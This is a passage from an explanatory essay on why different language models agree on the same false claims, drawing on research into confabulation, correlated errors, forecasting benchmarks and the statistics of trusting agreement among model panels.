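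Liu blames preference training because, in the Zephyr models, the rate was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after training on example answers and 4.0% after preference training. Those increases are small compared with Qwen's. The rate was only 0.5% in the Tülu 3 models, which also had preference training, so the effect depends heavily on how developers carry out the training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that training on example answers can make a model's replies more or less varied, depending on the model and the data.

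In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five base models and their post-trained versions 22,267 factual questions, and counted the wrong answers in which the model gave its words an average probability of at least 95%. The base models each made between 38 and 104 such errors, and the post-trained versions each made between 560 and 2,061. When the researchers sampled more answers to the questions behind these errors, the post-trained models repeated the same false name in 68.4% of cases.

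The average covers every token in a reply, so a predictable sentence around an invented name can raise it. The chat format encourages full sentences, which may account for some of the increase. But when Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models the same bare prompts as the base models, the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors. These errors made up about 5% to 16% of the post-trained models' wrong answers.

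This explains why a wrong answer can look settled when the model has no information to support it. It doesn't establish that another company's model would give the same wrong answer, and neither Liu nor Huang and colleagues compared the wrong answers of different models. The evidence that different models would give the same wrong answer is indirect, and comes from the shared preference for typical replies and the shared plots.

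### From invented characters to false claims

Hamilton and Mimno asked for fiction, so none of the 20,000 lighthouse stories is a confabulation. The names become false claims when someone presents them as those of real people. Cole reports that the software engineer Daniel May found "Elias Thorne" on Amazon as the author of alternative-medicine cancer handbooks, a book on Greek mythology, a thriller and a guide to YouTube's algorithm. ThriftBooks' *Elias Thorne* page lists books on early Gnostic beliefs and the Eleusinian mysteries alongside a comic western about animals. A real author could have that name, or several could use it as a pen name, but the range of subjects makes it unlikely that a single expert wrote all the books.

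Brzozowski and Chung traced the same thing in academic publishing. They first asked models for fictional experts. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the name "Elena Vasquez" in about two thirds of the requests for a single expert, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave "Aris Thorne" in 93%. GPT models most often gave "Elara Voss", though less consistently. They then searched Zenodo, a repository where anyone can deposit papers, for two journals that don't exist. They found 1,655 records with false publication dates, nearly all registered in March and April 2026. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, although they hadn't searched for her name.

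Here people, or programs they had set up, took a name that a model used by default in fiction and put it in a false record. A later model could learn from such records that Elena Vasquez is a materials scientist, and a search tool could also return them to a model as sources. Several companies' models might then make the same claim because it appeared in their training data or search results, even though only one company's model had originally used the name by default.

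A model might also use its fictional defaults directly when it has to supply a detail it has no information about, such as the author of a paper that doesn't exist. The evidence for this is thin, since Hamilton and Mimno asked only for fiction, as did Brzozowski and Chung. Unlike "Write a story", a factual question names a particular thing, so whatever the model has learned about that thing competes with the default. A model with good information about who kept a famous lighthouse is therefore unlikely to answer "Elias".

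A direct test would be to ask several models who kept real but obscure lighthouses in 1890, choosing lighthouses whose keepers are named in archives but not on the web. If Gemini tended to answer Elias and GPT tended to answer Mara, both would be confabulating from naming habits acquired in fiction. But because their answers differed, those habits would do little to explain why separately trained models so often give the same answer.

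## The same inference drawn from the same evidence

Models can also agree without copying anything, if each works out the same answer from general evidence. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), models inferred people's ethnicity from their names. They were just as accurate for people who first registered to vote after the training data ended, and for made-up names that appear in no voter file. The models can't have had a record of these people, so they must have relied on what is typical of a name.

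Models that rely on the same good pattern can predict well without knowing the answer, but they tend to make the same mistakes. For example, someone who has taken a spouse's surname may have a name typical of another group, and every model that infers group from names will tend to guess wrong about that person. Suppose a pattern gives the right answer in 90% of cases. Two models that follow it will both be wrong on the other 10%, whereas two models that erred independently at the same rate would both be wrong on only 1%.

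A model can present such an inference as a forecast or as a fact. General evidence can support the claim that people with a certain surname are usually Hispanic, but a flat claim that a particular voter is Hispanic goes beyond that evidence and is a confabulation.

Pre-training alone doesn't seem to teach a model to express this difference. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model only on Classical Chinese, with no post-training. Its perplexity was 2.39 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones, but it expressed doubt in only 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar questions, compared with 8.3% for familiar ones. The rate was higher for familiar questions apparently because Classical Chinese writers often put a phrase like "this foolish minister does not know" before a confident answer. Some of the invented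 events, such as a Tang general's campaign against the Arab Empire, are implausible, so the perplexity gap may partly measure implausibility, and a false claim that fits the usual pattern might not raise perplexity.

### Facts that no single document states

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can infer a fact from hints scattered across its training documents. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and places given code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. Each training run covered five such places, with about 5,000 statements for each, and every known city was at least 2,000 km away. A single distance only puts the place somewhere on a circle, so fixing its position takes several.

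When the researchers then asked which city a code stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time. A model that had learned the five names without matching them to the codes would have averaged at most 20%. GPT-3.5 failed when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt and didn't let it reason in writing, so it probably inferred the cities during training rather than working them out from remembered distances when asked.

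In another task, models had to learn from individual flips how often a coin lands heads. Telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The probabilities the trained models gave showed which coin each had learned in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4.

Treutlein and colleagues repeated the city experiment ten times with different codes, wording and order, and the models still tended towards the right cities. The hypothesis depends on this kind of convergence, but all ten models were trained from the same starting model. Each was also trained on thousands of examples about one narrow subject, and models did poorly on some harder tasks. Ordinary web text mixes such hints with much irrelevant material, so the experiments show that models can make these inferences but not how often they do.

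Later work found that models also draw broader inferences. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a study in which training a model to give 19th-century bird names made it behave more generally as if it were from the 19th century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that models can infer which sources are reliable and learn more from them, which might protect the models from some misconceptions.

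Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that the same process can produce false inferences. They fine-tuned five open models on facts about invented people. After learning that a few residents of Paris spoke French, the models could infer that another resident did too. But if a few residents of some place in the training data happened to program in Java, the models also tended to infer that a new resident did.

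The measure was the expected answer's average rank among ten candidates, with 0 as the top. For real pairs of cities and languages, the average was between 0.00 and 0.13. For arbitrary pairings, it ranged from 0.15 to 4.55. A model that guessed among the five answers of the right type would average 2. The evidence for false inference is therefore strong for some models and pairings and absent for others. Qwen-2 had the worst score, 4.55, on cities paired with the wrong languages, where its earlier training would have favoured the true ones.

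### Study results and events after the training data

A fairer test of prediction uses results published after the training data ended. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced BrainBench, which pairs the abstract of a real neuroscience paper with a version that reports a different result. Models beat experts at picking the real one, and were right more often when they were more confident. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) explains that a model's choice is the abstract with the lower perplexity, and reports that models trained on reversed text also did very well. BrainBench therefore rewards general pattern learning, possibly including sensitivity to small oddities in the altered wording.

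*SciPredict* (2026) tested how well models could predict the outcomes of 405 recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and human experts about 20%. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were. Newer models may do better, but users couldn't rely on the confidence of models like these to decide which predictions to trust.

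To check whether such scores come from memory, *PreScience* (2026) compared how well models predicted the contributions of papers from the month before and the month after their training cutoff. GPT-5.2's average score fell only from 5.71 to 5.60, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 4.90 to 5.06. This is some evidence against memorisation, but a model may have learned little about papers from the last month before its cutoff and could still have memorised older ones.

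In *Priced Guidance* (2026), Claude Opus 5 received only a paper's title and had to describe its problem, method and findings. Another model scored the description from 0 to 100. The average was 87.9 for papers from November 2025 and 52.6 for those from December, so the earlier scores evidently depended on memory. The December average suggests that a model can guess much of a paper it has never seen from the title alone. But there is no score for a random description to compare it with, and a few of the December papers may have been in the training data.

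Memory can also make models look like better forecasters than they are. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models without web access to estimate the probability of events from a prediction market. Leading commercial models had a 35.8% advantage over small ones, but only 8.9% on the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff.

The best systems nevertheless forecast well. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The comparison extrapolates from human forecasts collected in 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant.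 The top ForecastBench system searches for current documents before it forecasts, so its score measures inference from those documents as well as from its training.

### Whether forecasting errors match

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports highly correlated errors between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but this is partly because each model's error is measured against the same outcome. Excluding the questions whose outcomes the models had probably learned in training barely changed the correlation, and doesn't remove this effect. Better evidence is that all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes" on average, by 7 percentage points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini.

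*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the forecasts themselves. Seven models gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win in 104 football matches, and the average correlation between two models' forecasts was 0.943. One way to tell how much difference this leaves is to average the forecasts. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, give the standard identity for squared error:

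(p̄ − y)² = average of (p_b − y)² − average of (p_b − p̄)²

Here p_b is each model's forecast, p̄ is their average and y is the outcome, 1 or 0. The last term measures how much the forecasts differ, so averaging identical forecasts does not reduce the error. In the football test, the models' errors ranged from 0.506 to 0.546, and averaging reduced the error by only 0.0047, less than 1%. Much of the remaining error must come from the unpredictability of football, which no forecaster could avoid.

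Aitchison and colleagues gave models the same evidence on 113 questions about world events. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made very similar forecasts. Grok 4's forecasts differed more but were about as accurate, so the same evidence doesn't always lead to the same inference. The researchers suggest Grok's pre-training may have been more distinctive.

Models can make similar forecasts and still be correct. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, two good forecasters should both say 70%. To find shared errors, researchers need the true probability, which a single real outcome doesn't reveal. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) used computer simulations to obtain it. The researchers paused a simulated world, gave models a written report on it, and then continued the simulation from that point 1,000 times with different random numbers. The share of runs in which an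 event happened was its probability. The worlds were new, so no web page could contain the outcomes.

In a city-building game, all 24 models overestimated the probability of rare events, with average forecasts of 5% to 30% for events whose average probability was 1.5%. Part of the overestimate is a selection effect, because the researchers chose these events for being rare. A forecaster who errs in both directions will look too high on events chosen that way.

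Stronger evidence comes from a strategy game in which models read a written report and forecast what would happen later. If their forecasts were good, outcomes would exceed their 75th percentile 25% of the time, but 150 turns ahead this happened 55.8% of the time on average. Most quantities in the game grow strongly after the report ends, and a simple forecast based on growth in other games beat every model. The models had the same incomplete evidence and mostly underestimated what would follow, as people might if they judged a new town by its first few years.

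Matching forecasts can have other causes too. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) found that preference training raised the correlation between agents' errors by 0.24 to 0.46, compared with versions that had only been through the earlier training on example answers. Mixing different models lowered the correlation from 0.68 to 0.40. These comparisons are more informative than the correlations alone, because the shared outcomes affect both sides of each comparison.

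The questions that models get wrong only partly overlap with those that other forecasters get wrong. *TimeSeek* (2026) compared the size of ten models' errors with the size of prediction markets' errors on the same questions and found correlations of only 0.19 to 0.41. These correlations ignore the direction of the errors, so they aren't comparable with the correlations between models.

### Whether models share a picture of the world

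In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a general reason why models might make the same inferences. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they have different designs or learn from different data. A representation is the list of numbers a model computes for an input, and similar inputs tend to get similar lists.

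Their main measure compares each input's nearest neighbours in two models. For an input x and a chosen number k,

overlap = |N_A(x) ∩ N_B(x)| / k

where N_A(x) and N_B(x) are the k inputs closest to x in models A and B. The final score is the average over all inputs. If k is 10 and the two models have four of the same neighbours for "dolphin", the overlap is 0.4. With 1,000 inputs, unrelated models would score about 0.01. Measured similarity rose with capability, even between models of text and models of images.

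Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores merely because they are larger. They corrected for this with a permutation test, which shuffles how inputs are paired across the two models being compared to find the score expected by chance. After the correction, the convergence of overall structure largely disappeared. Different models still placed the same inputs near each other, but the distances between those inputs did not match.

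*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that the neighbour measure ignores distances, whereas Huh and colleagues' idealised theory implies that distances should match too. The original evidence therefore supported a weaker claim than the hypothesis.

Agreement on neighbours could still be enough to make models confabulate the same claims. A model with no information about a village's main industry might give the answer that fits similar villages, and another model that treats the same villages as similar would give the same answer. But these studies compare only representations, and nobody seems to have tested whether models with more similar neighbours confabulate more alike. Similar representations also don't show that the models have learned the world accurately, because text that repeats a misconception could shape both models' representations in the same way.

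The models in *Shared Imagination* agreed about invented concepts. A shared picture of the real world can't fully explain this, because there were no facts about those concepts to predict. The models could still draw the same inference from a concept's name, so the claim that models make the same inferences is easier to defend than the claim that they agree because they predict well.

### Models trained only on older text

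Some researchers train models only on text from before a set date. If such a model makes a claim that nobody had written down by then, it must have inferred the claim, provided that the training data contains no later text.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913 (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). They described historical events to the model and asked for the year and further information. On the strict test, the better of its two post-trained versions answered correctly for 6.2% of events before the cutoff and 0.1% of those after it. Details of particular events evidently can rarely be inferred from earlier text, but the model's poor recall of events before the cutoff makes this a weak test.

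Two of its correct answers about later events were about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to publications that the library had dated by the year the series began. They also report that Talkie-1930, a model with a 1930 cutoff, correctly named who was US president in 1936. They attribute this to leaked text, which is likely, but Franklin Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, so a lucky guess is possible.

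Leaks can be hard to detect from a model's answers. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) tried to build a model of Chinese text written before 1840. Liu initially dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines, which assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of 502 to 557. The resulting model could continue a list of emperors' reign names past 1850.

After a more careful cleaning, the new model no longer did so. Asked to continue the words "The fire-wheel carriage is", a mid-19th-century term for the train, the old model explained that this was what people now call a train. The new one wrote that the carriage got its name from the force of fire. Liu picked this example for illustration, but it is a good example of a plausible answer inferred from a name. Searches of the cleaned text still found at least four whole books that seem to date from after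 1840, and none of the tests on the model revealed them.

Model series with successive training cutoffs offer a better way to date a claim. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists TiMaGPT, a series of twelve small models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, and ChronoGPT, with yearly versions from 1999 to 2024. Researchers could ask each version the same question and check whether any model makes a false claim even though its cutoff predates the first web page containing that claim. No such study of shared confabulations seems to exist.

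### What each cause predicts for a new claim

The possible causes of agreement predict different results in three situations. The table includes knowledge for comparison.

| Reason for the answer | Event after every model's cutoff | Model trained only on text from before the claim appeared | Typical answer is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared web text | Little agreement, unless pages had predicted the outcome | Doesn't make the claim | Models agree on it only if enough pages contain it |
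| Shared fine-tuning data or another model's output | Agreement where a shared habit fills the gap | Doesn't make the claim, unless modern examples taught it | Models agree on it only if the examples contain or encourage it |
| Same inference from general evidence | Agreement continues, and is right about as often as the typical outcome occurs | Makes the claim if the pattern is already in the older text | Models agree on it even if no page contains it |
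| Knowledge of the case | None, so a good model declines or gives a forecast | Can't give the answer, except by luck | Models give the true answer |

The models' close agreement on football matches is some evidence that they inferred their answers, since no page written before the matches could contain the results. But those pages can contain other people's predictions, and models can agree on a probability more easily than on an invented detail. Comparing their claims about who scored and in which minute would be a harder test.

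Models trained on older text can separate the causes only if their post-training also draws on old text. Luo and colleagues limited TypewriterLM's example answers almost entirely to words from the historical passages behind them, whereas GPT-1900 learned from answers that modern models wrote freely. GPT-1900 could pick up a modern habit from those answers even if its pre-training text contained nothing later than 1900.

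Suppose a small town has a Station Road but never had a railway station. If several models say that it had one, and a search of their training text finds no page with that mistake, they have probably drawn the same inference from the name. A learned association between "Station Road" and railway stations would have the same effect, but that is probably no different from a simple inference. A model would need some information about the town to answer correctly, so cases like this clearly separate knowledge from good prediction.

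## What agreement between models is worth as evidence

Suppose 30% of a set of claims are true, and a language model asserts 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 300 are true, and the model asserts 240 of them. It also asserts 140 of the 700 false ones. So 240 of the 380 claims it asserts, or 63%, are true.

Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × P(assertion | true) / P(assertion | false)

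One model's assertion multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, raising them from 3 to 7 to 12 to 7, which is 63% again. If two more models with the same rates also assert the claim, and the three err independently, each assertion multiplies the odds by 4, so they become 192 to 7, or about 96%. But if the three models always give the same answer, the chance that all three assert the claim is still 80% when it is true and 20% when it is false. Their agreement then multiplies the odds by 4 only once, and the probability stays at 63%.

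Here, models make a claim "independently" if, given whether the claim is true, knowing that one model makes it doesn't help predict whether another will. Accurate models often agree on true claims because they are accurate, so frequent agreement doesn't by itself suggest copying. The value of agreement as evidence depends on how much more often the models agree on a true claim than on a false one.

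Models can also copy each other after a question is asked, if they see each other's answers. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small models changed their confidence in a claim after a message from another model, then used the results to simulate groups of 10,000. With four of the eight models, the groups became confident in false claims no matter how their members were connected. Larger models may resist this better, but agreement reached through discussion shouldn't count as several separate answers.

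### Two models accepting the same false claim

False agreement is the event that two models both accept the same false claim. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts. The covariance of their errors is the chance that both err minus p₁p₂, the chance if they were independent. The error correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and a yes-or-no event with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives

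P(false agreement) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises that rate to about 2.5%, five times as high. The rate can never exceed 5%, because the two models can't both accept more false claims than the more accurate one accepts on its own.

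In the opening example, the claim has a 63% probability of being true after one model asserts it. A second, independent assertion would raise that to 87%. If the two models' answers have a correlation of 0.3, both for true claims and for false ones, the second assertion raises it only to 77%.

Choosing a model whose errors are less correlated with the other model's doesn't always reduce false agreement. Suppose someone replaces the model that errs 5% of the time with one that errs 20% of the time, and the correlation falls from 0.3 to 0.2. False agreement still rises from 2.5% to 4.4%, because the new model makes more errors.

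Gorbett and colleagues found something similar. Errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family, but false agreement hardly changed. With one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activity, the rate of false agreement was 9.8% of false claims within families and 8.9% across them. With another method, the rates were 8.4% and 8.9%. About half of the false agreement came from the p₁p₂ term, which a lower correlation doesn't affect, and the drop in correlation accounted for only about one percentage point. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing a particular pair is much more useful than choosing a second model because a different company made it.

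### Checking with opposite claims

Measuring how often two models agree on false claims normally requires claims whose truth is already known. Gorbett and colleagues devised a partial check that doesn't. They paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", and had each model judge the two separately. One claim in each pair must be false, so if both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever one it is. The share of pairs on which this happens is therefore a minimum for their rate of false agreement.

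Suppose two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 both also accept the true one. The check detects those 6. In the other 4, both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller", which is consistent and so looks like two correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues call this a shared flip.

They tested the check with 15 open models of between 1.7 billion and 405 billion weights. Some models tended to answer "yes" to everything, which made contradictions common and made the check look better than it is. After correcting for this on three datasets, they found that between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, depending on the dataset. The check could confirm only 2% to 11%. On simple factual statements like the ones about 61 and 72, less than 3% of jointly accepted claims were false. The models had to answer without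 reasoning first, so these rates may be too high for assistants that do reason first.

Gorbett and colleagues also prove that no analysis of the verdicts alone can find the shared flips without further assumptions. Swapping the true and false labels within a pair would leave every verdict unchanged but turn agreement on the truth into a shared error. This limitation is serious when models confabulate consistently. A model that confidently asserts that a seahorse emoji exists will probably also reject the claim that none exists, so several such models would pass the check.

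### When a whole panel gives one wrong answer

If a question has many possible answers, models that are all wrong may still disagree. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, derived a formula for the chance that all M models in a panel give the same wrong answer:

P(same wrong answer) = s^M × ∏ ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j), for j from 0 to M − 1, with k = 1/ρ − 1

Here, a is the models' average accuracy, ρ is their error correlation, and s is the chance that a model gives the shared wrong answer when it errs. The formula assumes that difficulty varies by question but not by model. A high ρ means that most questions are either easy for every model or hard for every model.

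For three models with an accuracy of 0.7, a correlation of 0.5 and a shared-answer rate of 0.5, k is 1 and the product is 0.3/1 × 1.3/2 × 2.3/3. The first fraction means that the first model errs 30% of the time. When it does, the question is probably hard, so the second errs 65% of the time, and when both err, the third errs 77% of the time. All three are wrong on about 15% of questions. In those cases, the chance that they all give the shared answer is 0.5³, or 12.5%, so they unanimously give the same wrong answer 1.9% of the time. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 0.3%.

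The same assumptions give the chance that all three are right, which is 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.9, or 54%. A unanimous answer is then right 54 times for every 1.9 times that it is wrong. How reliable it is depends heavily on s:

| Chance that an error is the shared wrong answer | Unanimous answer right, correlation 0.5 | Unanimous answer right, independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.97% | 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 96.6% | 99.0% |
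| 0.8 | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| 1 | 78.2% | 92.7% |

The bottom row applies to any yes-or-no question, because such a question has only one wrong answer. Agreement that a seahorse emoji exists is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement on the result of a long calculation, even if the models are equally accurate in both cases. A question with many possible answers can still be near the bottom of the table if one wrong answer is much more likely than the others.

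Liu compared the formula with the answers of four models (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5) on seven tests. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, all four gave the same wrong answer 0.4% of the time, and the formula predicted 0.6%. On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, both figures were 3.0%. On MMLU-Pro, which offers up to ten options, the actual rate was 14.3% and the formula predicted 15.5%.

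The predictions used an extended version of the formula that allows for several popular wrong answers. With only one popular wrong answer, the formula predicted 41% for MMLU-Pro. Liu calls the law "parameter-free" because nothing in it is adjusted to fit the result. But its inputs come from graded answers to questions of the same kind, so people can't use it to judge how far to trust a panel on a subject without graded answers.

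### Unanimous answers in mathematics and science

On MATH-500, the four models all gave the same answer on 85% of the problems, and those answers were right 99.5% of the time. Agreement is such a good sign there because two models that go wrong at different steps of a calculation will usually end up with different numbers. On GPQA, unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time, and on MMLU-Pro 70.2%.

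The science figure rests on very few answers. Six shared errors and an accuracy of 76.9% imply that the panel was unanimous on only about 26 of the 198 questions. Liu examined all six errors. In two, the panel was right, but the grading program had rejected the way the models wrote the answer. Counting those two as correct raises the figure to about 85%. In a third, the models gave an energy per mole where the official answer was the same quantity per gram.

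Another of the six looks more like a real shared misconception. A question described an absorption line from a distant source, and all four models connected it with the 21-centimetre line of hydrogen. The official answer was the cold atomic gas between the stars. The models seem to have relied on a standard association instead of working through the case described.

The panel's low scores are a further reason to doubt the grading. Its most common answer was marked correct on just 37% of GPQA and 46% of MMLU-Pro, while *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports about 85% on each for the best single model. Liu's grading may therefore have rejected many more correct answers, and some of the 14.3% of shared errors on MMLU-Pro may not be errors. Agreement is probably less reliable in science than in mathematics, but these figures likely exaggerate the difference.

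### Why several models can beat one

Liu also tested whether asking different models works better than asking one model many times. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the most common of 32 answers from Qwen3-235B was right 43% of the time, while the most common answer from the four-model panel, with one answer per model, was right 70% of the time.

Some of that gain comes from adding better models. When panels were matched on their members' average accuracy, those with different models still scored 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points higher. But that is only four or five problems out of 30, and the advantage almost disappeared on the 2025 competition and on GPQA. Errors were also less correlated between different models. The correlation averaged 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between families.

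Agreement between models is also good evidence that a reference is real. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four academic fields and looked up the results in three databases. Only 16.5% of the titles that only one model gave were real, compared with 87.4% of those that two models gave and 95.6% of those that three or more gave. A title contains many words that can vary, so two models seldom invent the same one.

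The contrast comes partly from how Naser matched titles. A real paper with a slightly garbled title could count as fabricated. It would also count as a title that only one model gave, because other models would rarely garble it in the same way. More than half of the "fabricated" references were near matches of this kind. When Naser had a model with web search check 75 near matches, 71 turned out to be real papers. The true share of real references among single-model titles is therefore well above 16.5%, but the share rises too much with agreement for title matching to explain the whole contrast.

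For references, one model repeating a title was about as informative as two models agreeing on it. Of the titles a model gave in at least two of three attempts, 88.9% were real, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once. Even one model's repetition is useful evidence if the titles it invents change from one attempt to the next.

### One model agreeing with itself

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found the opposite on GPQA. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the questions where its answers showed high agreement. This figure measures the model's consistency with itself, not agreement between different models. Participants on a university course put each question to the model 50 times, and "high agreement" means that at least 80% of the answers were the same.

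GPT-4.1 reached high agreement on 77% of GPQA questions. Its most common answer was right 52% of the time on those questions, compared with 48% overall. High agreement therefore multiplied the odds that the answer was right by less than 1.2, so it was almost useless as evidence.

Part of the reason is that the model sometimes kept choosing the same letter even when the answer beside it changed. When the audit shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common choice had the same content in every order on only 56% of them. Self-consistency was more useful for some other models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 63% of a smaller set of GPQA questions, and on 80% of those where it was highly consistent. When GPT-4.1-mini reasoned in writing first, its error rate at high agreement fell from 39% to 28%.

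The audit's comparison of GPT-4.1 with three Claude models also gives a rough estimate of how often their shared answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 gave the same most common answer as each Claude model on 22 to 29 of the 46 questions (48% to 63%). Ten of the answers it shared with Claude Haiku 4.5 were wrong, as were ten of those it shared with Claude Sonnet 4.6. So when these models from different companies agreed, they were wrong between 34% and 45% of the time. The sample is small and some of the official answers may be mistaken, but this rate is far higher than the 0.5% that Liu found in mathematics.

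### How many votes a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on how much independent information a panel provides. The calculation comes from survey statistics. Averaging k independent measurements divides the variance by k. If each pair of measurements has a correlation of φ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)φ. The panel is then as good as a smaller number of independent votes:

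effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models from seven companies judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The label that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judgments were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same average correlation would be worth only 1/0.39, or just under 2.6, independent judges.

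The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% by voting. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from two companies, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

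These figures depend on treating the human majority as the truth. If 55 people out of 100 choose one label and 45 choose another, a model that gives the second label hasn't clearly made a mistake, yet every model that gives it is marked as making the same error. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagreed. But on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes, so ambiguity explains only a small part of the result.

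The "two votes" figure also fits the unanimous answers. Each judge was right about 68% of the time. If two independent judges with that accuracy split their errors evenly between the two wrong labels, they would be right about 90% of the time when they agreed. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

The effective number of votes is a poor guide to the mathematics results, though. Liu's four models had an error correlation of 0.47 on MATH-500, which by the same formula makes them worth only 1.7 votes. The correlation on GPQA was almost the same, at 0.46. The formula depends on how often models are wrong on the same questions, not on whether their wrong answers match. Two wrong answers match much of the time when there are only three labels to choose from, but usually don't when the answer is a number. A panel with few effective votes can therefore still be very reliable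 when it agrees unanimously on a numerical answer.

### When every model is wrong

Comparing models two at a time also can't show how often all of them fail together. In the example below, three models answer four questions in two different ways:

| Question | Models wrong in case A | Models wrong in case B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three | None |
| 2 | First | First and second |
| 3 | Second | First and third |
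| 4 | Third | Second and third |

In both cases, each model gets two of the four questions wrong, and each pair of models is wrong together on exactly one, which is the average for independent models with that error rate. All the pairwise correlations are therefore zero. But all three models fail together on one question in case A and on none in case B.

Chen proves the general version of this and shows how it limits systems that combine models. A system that votes, or that sends each question to the most suitable model, always returns an answer that one of its models gave, so it is wrong whenever all of them are wrong. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 100% minus the share of questions that every model gets wrong.

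Chen measured that share for 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Chen infers that some questions cause all the models to fail at once, beyond their usual tendency to find the same questions hard. With only 17 such problems, a handful of wrong official answers would have the same effect.

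The format of the question had an even larger effect. When 79 GPQA questions came with answer options, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the options, every model failed on 10 of the same questions, or 12.7%. A panel of five language models graded these answers, and such graders can share errors too. Still, the main reason for the difference is probably that some models guess the right option by luck. If 50 models each guessed at random among four options, the chance that all of them would be wrong is less than one in a million. Multiple choice therefore makes it rarer for all models to be wrong, even though it makes their wrong answers match more often.

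A lucky guess helps only if someone can tell it is correct. On the multiple-choice version of GPQA, picking a correct answer whenever any model gave one would have beaten the best single model by 15 percentage points. Chen didn't test whether a system could do this on GPQA, but on an easier mix of questions, four automatic methods for choosing a model achieved almost none of the possible gain. Simple voting often made things worse. Averaged over all 455 trios from a panel of 15 models, a majority vote was 10 points less accurate than the best of the three on MMLU-Pro, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

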